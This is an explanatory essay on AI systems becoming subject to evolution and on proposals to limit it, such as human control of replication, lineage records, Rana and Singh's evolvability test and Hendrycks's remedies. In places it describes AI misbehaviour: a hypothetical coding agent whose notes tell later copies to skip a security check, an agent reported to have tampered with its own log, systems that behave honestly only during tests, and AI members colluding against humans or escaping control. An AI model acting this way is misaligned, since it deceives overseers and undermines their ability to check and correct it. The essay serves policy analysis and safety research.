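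Rainey and Szathmáry define a transition differently. If AI replaced humans, the two wouldn't have merged, so this wouldn't be a transition in Rainey's sense. It could still be one under Szathmáry's older definition, because AI stores and transmits information in a new way. In Rainey's scenario, humans survive because the larger unit they form with AI can't reproduce without them, whereas in Szathmáry's, AI reproduces on its own and can succeed even if humans don't survive.

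One of Rainey's examples is a biological precedent for this separation. In a few animals, cancer cells have escaped the body that produced them and become infectious. One such cancer has passed between dogs for thousands of years. Its cells originally came from one dog, but they now evolve as a separate lineage at the expense of other dogs. Similarly, we can't tell from AI's human origin whether it would become a partner or a parasite.

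A merger might not protect humans permanently either. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, had completely lost the mitochondria its ancestors had. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy in other ways, and it had acquired bacterial genes for the one essential job that mitochondria still did. Humans would face a similar risk in a partnership with AI if machines learned to generate the power, make the chips and do everything else the partnership needed people for.

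## Proposals for limiting selection on AI

Natural selection needs copying, inheritance and differences in success, so people could in principle stop it by removing any one of them. Müller and colleagues propose acting on all three by controlling which AI systems replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they don't favor deceptive systems.

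### Control over copying

The researchers' strictest demand is that AI reproduction stay under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to give approval before each deployment and before an AI system starts hosting itself. The researchers also call for licensing, audits and staged model releases. In Beijing in 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed a similar red line, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

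One objection is that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Hugging Face can delete the model's page, but the copies that people have downloaded remain, so absolute control over these models is already impossible. But large models need powerful processors, and the companies that rent out those processors could still check that a person is responsible for each account. Developers could also test a new model's ability to replicate before publishing its weights. Neither measure would do much about small models on household devices, if such models become able to spread.

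Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for evasion, but this applies only to a population that is already trying to get past the controls. If no AI lineage is yet replicating on its own, a rule that blocks most routes to replication leaves very little for selection to act on. Even after an escape, imperfect removal can end a lineage if it destroys copies faster than they multiply. I think absolute control is a reasonable aim, but partial control is still worth having.

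Boudry, who also favours a ban, thinks somebody will probably release a self-replicating agent eventually, by accident or on purpose.

### Records of descent

Inheritance is harder to prevent, because people fine-tune a model so that the new version keeps what the old one learned. The proposals therefore focus on tracing it. The Brighter Side of News reports that the PNAS paper recommends reviewing adapters and merges and recording their origins. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that also cover prompts, memories, tools, reward models and deployment settings.

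Cattle breeding shows why records of ancestry could help. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters, and breeders prized his descendants for their milk. He also carried a mutation that kills calves before birth if they inherit it from both parents. By 2016 geneticists had traced the mutation to him and estimated that it had caused about half a million lost pregnancies. Breeders had controlled the whole process but unknowingly spread the mutation around the world. Once they knew its origin, they could avoid mating two carriers. With similar records, AI developers could find every model that contains a faulty adapter.

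Criminals won't keep honest lineage records, and even well-meaning developers often leave gaps, as the missing parents in Cebrian's study show. Researchers can sometimes detect descent without records by comparing two models' weights, but this doesn't work if a model learned only from another's output or if its owner keeps the weights secret. Lineage records are therefore likely to help more with accidents than with deliberate misuse.

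### Applying Rana and Singh's test to a coding agent

Rana and Singh argue that regulators first need a way to tell when an AI system has become able to evolve. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks the whole system, including the tools and memory around the model, for five properties.

A hypothetical agent fixes bugs for a software company. It runs on a commercial model and keeps a file of notes, which it reads before each task and updates afterwards. When a project goes well, engineers copy the agent's notes into new projects.

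| Property | Does the coding agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Replicates or creates new instances by itself | Partly: it can start helper agents, but they stop when the task ends |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes: new projects begin with notes from old ones |
| Produces variation | Yes: it rewrites its notes after every task |
| Faces selection | Yes: engineers copy the notes from projects that finish quickly and pass their tests |
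| Can act on its environment | Yes: it has a command line and can download software |

An ordinary AI agent that leaves notes for later copies of itself already has most of what evolution requires. Suppose one copy writes a note telling later copies to skip a slow security check. Its project finishes early, and the engineers copy the notes. They are still breeding the agents, but carelessly, so a bad habit spreads without anyone having chosen it.

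Since ordinary agents can have most of the five properties, much depends on the thresholds Rana and Singh would set for release. The agent must not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Our example agent would pass if it had no payment details or cloud passwords and a person approved every release. It would fail if the company automatically released any code that passed its tests and the agent could edit the program that runs the agent itself.

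The agent would also have to work in a sandbox, which unrestricted downloads would weaken. A separate system would have to log the agent's high-risk actions, because the agent could tamper with its own log, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did when it removed the markers from its log.

Another threshold requires each variant to carry a digital signature that the company can revoke. Because our agent changes its notes after every task, the company would have to sign each new version or stop the notes from changing between reviews. Finally, the developer would have to specify shutdown tests in advance to check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar situations. Those tests should use the agent with its current notes, since a fresh copy might behave differently.

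Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds but mostly list prohibitions and requirements. They don't say, for example, how many times an agent may revise its memory before someone must review it.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks groups his remedies under objectives, internal safety and institutions. He expects each to fail sometimes and recommends combining them, so that one may work when another fails.

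Objectives are what developers reward in training. Hendrycks shows how rewards can go wrong with the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. He also worries about an AI system that pursues one value to an extreme, and suggests giving it a "moral parliament". The system would simulate delegates for several moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true, and follow the deal they reach. Utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier digital minds, while Kantian delegates would forbid killing but care little about welfare. The two groups could agree to keep humans alive and make human lives go well.

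Developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so regulators were rewarding cars for passing the test. The routine deception tests that the PNAS paper recommends could fail in the same way, if AI systems recognised the tests and behaved honestly only during them.

One internal safety measure is an artificial conscience, a separate module that checks each action the agent considers and blocks the unacceptable ones. Researchers or other neural networks could also inspect a model for harmful plans. Making an AI system report its beliefs honestly would help too, but Hendrycks points out that it could deceive itself, as people do. For example, 94 per cent of academics in one survey placed themselves in the top half of their field. A system that believed a dangerous plan was safe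 could pass an honesty check.

Müller and colleagues worry that testers judge only outward behaviour, which inspection would partly address. However, if developers retrain every model that an inspection tool flags until the tool stops flagging it, they select both for safe models and for models that the tool can't read. As a precaution, developers could reserve some inspection methods for the final check and never train against them. If a model failed that check, its developer would have to go back to an earlier version instead of adjusting the model until it passed.

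Hendrycks proposes an institution he calls an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, would act together against any system that tried to seize power. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a ruling power that people accept in exchange for protection. Hendrycks draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that humans band together to resist individuals who try to dominate them.

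The Leviathan, a group of AI systems that would keep other AI systems in check, works only if no single system is stronger than all the others combined. It would be disastrous if its members colluded against humans. Hendrycks suggests designing the members so that they can't function properly unless people are doing well, but he expects selection to favour systems that escape this requirement, because they could work more efficiently. The Leviathan might therefore protect people for a while, but less well once AI no longer needed them.

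Hendrycks also wants regulators to act before accidents happen, whereas aviation rules mostly came after crashes. He opposes giving AI systems rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems continue. He also advises against building AI that can suffer. If developers did so anyway, perhaps unknowingly, denying those systems rights could be a serious wrong.

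### When regulating a race helps

Developers may not adopt any of these measures if caution means losing to a rival. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his colleagues have studied this problem with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. In their models, this happens because development teams imitate successful rivals.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race between teams to dominate a field through AI. In each round, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or ignore them and move faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, but teams that ignore safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything they gained.

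Suppose two teams compete for a prize much bigger than the other gains and costs. Unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast and have a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The table gives a team's average winnings, as a fraction of the prize, in the time a safe team needs to finish one race. Faster teams can finish more races in that time.

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 0.50 | 0 |
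| Unsafe team | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each team earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But each earns only 0.375 if both are unsafe, compared with 0.50 if both are safe, so regulation could make both better off.

The result depends on the risk. If r is the chance of disaster and s is the speed of an unsafe team, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when

r > 1 − 1/s

But safety spreads by imitation only when it also pays on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires

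r > 1 − 1/(3s)

*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) concludes that AI development needs regulation only when the risk from skipping safety falls in a middle range. If teams that skip safety develop AI 1.5 times as fast, that range is a 33 to 78 per cent chance of disaster. Within it, teams would be better off if they all chose safety, but they won't choose it. Above 78 per cent, the danger to themselves is enough to make safety spread without regulation. Below 33 per cent, teams do better by taking the risk.

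*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that when a regulator punishes all unsafe teams, unsafe behaviour falls where the risk is moderate, but beneficial innovation is also suppressed where the risk is low. Punishing only teams that break a voluntary promise to be safe avoids most of this damage. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, 2020) also considers rewards, which can speed up safe teams without holding back useful innovation.

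These conclusions need a large qualification for AI that spreads beyond its developer, because the basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. At a 10 per cent risk, for example, two unsafe teams earn 0.675 each and regulation seems harmful. But if each disaster also did outsiders damage worth more than about 1.2 times the prize, society would be better off with safe teams. An uncontrolled AI lineage could easily do that much damage, so regulation would be justified at a much lower risk than the model's thresholds suggest. Nobody has measured these quantities for real AI companies.

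### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's 2004 paper concerns a much more distant future. People value humour, love, play and art, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that agents with these interests will always be the fittest. Some of these traits may have spread because they showed qualities that were hard to fake, such as a quick mind. If future agents could prove their abilities with less effort, time spent on jokes or music would only slow them down.

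A small difference in growth would then be enough for one group to dominate. Suppose one group reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a little on enjoyment and grows by 9 per cent. If they start equal, the second group's share falls to about 1 per cent in 500 years. In a bleaker scenario, people who have copied their minds into computers replace one mental function after another with more efficient modules until no conscious person is left, though the economy could keep growing.

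A country that tried to protect the slower way of life would lose influence to countries that didn't. Bostrom therefore argues that, if valued traits are at a disadvantage, only a singleton could save them in the long run, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its rule and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could change what succeeds, for example by taxing agents that care only about growth and subsidising those that live as we would want.

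The AI Leviathan is meant to preserve many independent powers, but a Leviathan that could reliably overrule every member would be close to a singleton. The objection to both, and to complete central control of AI reproduction, is that whoever runs the system could abuse it. Bostrom acknowledges that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Hendrycks worries that a repressive government could build its own values into a powerful AI system and make them almost impossible to reverse.

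One reply is that governments could agree to ban self-replicating AI, and let inspectors from several countries verify the ban, without putting a single body in control of AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, international inspectors check compliance, but no world government owns the reactors. This approach has limits, since India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970. Violations of an AI ban could also be harder to contain, because a self-replicating AI might make more copies of itself, which a bomb can't do.

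### The costs of precaution

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that because society might collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

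*Instrumental succession* recommends almost the opposite: enabling AI to improve itself with humans in the loop, then gradually moving people out of specific oversight roles while keeping meaningful oversight of the whole system. It also warns against unnecessary barriers to AI's capabilities and to communication between AI systems.

The worst case under strict controls is permanent tyranny, so planning for the worst case doesn't clearly favour them. The Rio Declaration's condition that measures be cost-effective is a more useful test. A ban on agents that copy themselves to other machines without permission passes easily, since few legitimate products need to do this. Lineage records would take developers some time and paperwork. Restricting open weights would be a much greater burden, because safety researchers study them and smaller companies build on them, so it needs stronger evidence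 that a particular model could spread.

### Laws and company policies

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among possible systemic risks (Recital 110). Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful new models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, names loss of control as one of the risks they must consider. Developers therefore have to consider replication, but the Act doesn't ban it.

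The EU AI Act only partly covers models derived from other models. A company that modifies a general-purpose model may have to document its changes, but under the European Commission's guidelines this generally applies only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, and to report serious incidents to the state. These reports could reveal an escape, but the law mainly requires disclosure and does not limit replication.

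Older laws against hacking cover some cases. In 1990 an American court convicted Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disrupted thousands of computers. Such laws help less if an AI system pays for its servers, or if nobody intended it to break in.

Some company policies used to address replication more directly. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a threshold for autonomous replication, which the company replaced in October 2024 with a broader checkpoint for autonomous abilities. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and run additional copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company dropped it in the February 2025 version. In April 2025 OpenAI listed autonomous replication as a subject for research, but its framework set no capability threshold for it.

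Rana and Singh argue that frameworks such as the AI Act and the risk-management guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) don't identify when a single AI system has become a population of lasting, changeable agents. For example, neither the AI Act's rules on model modification nor California's law would require the owner of the coding agent described above to record which projects had inherited the note about skipping the security check.
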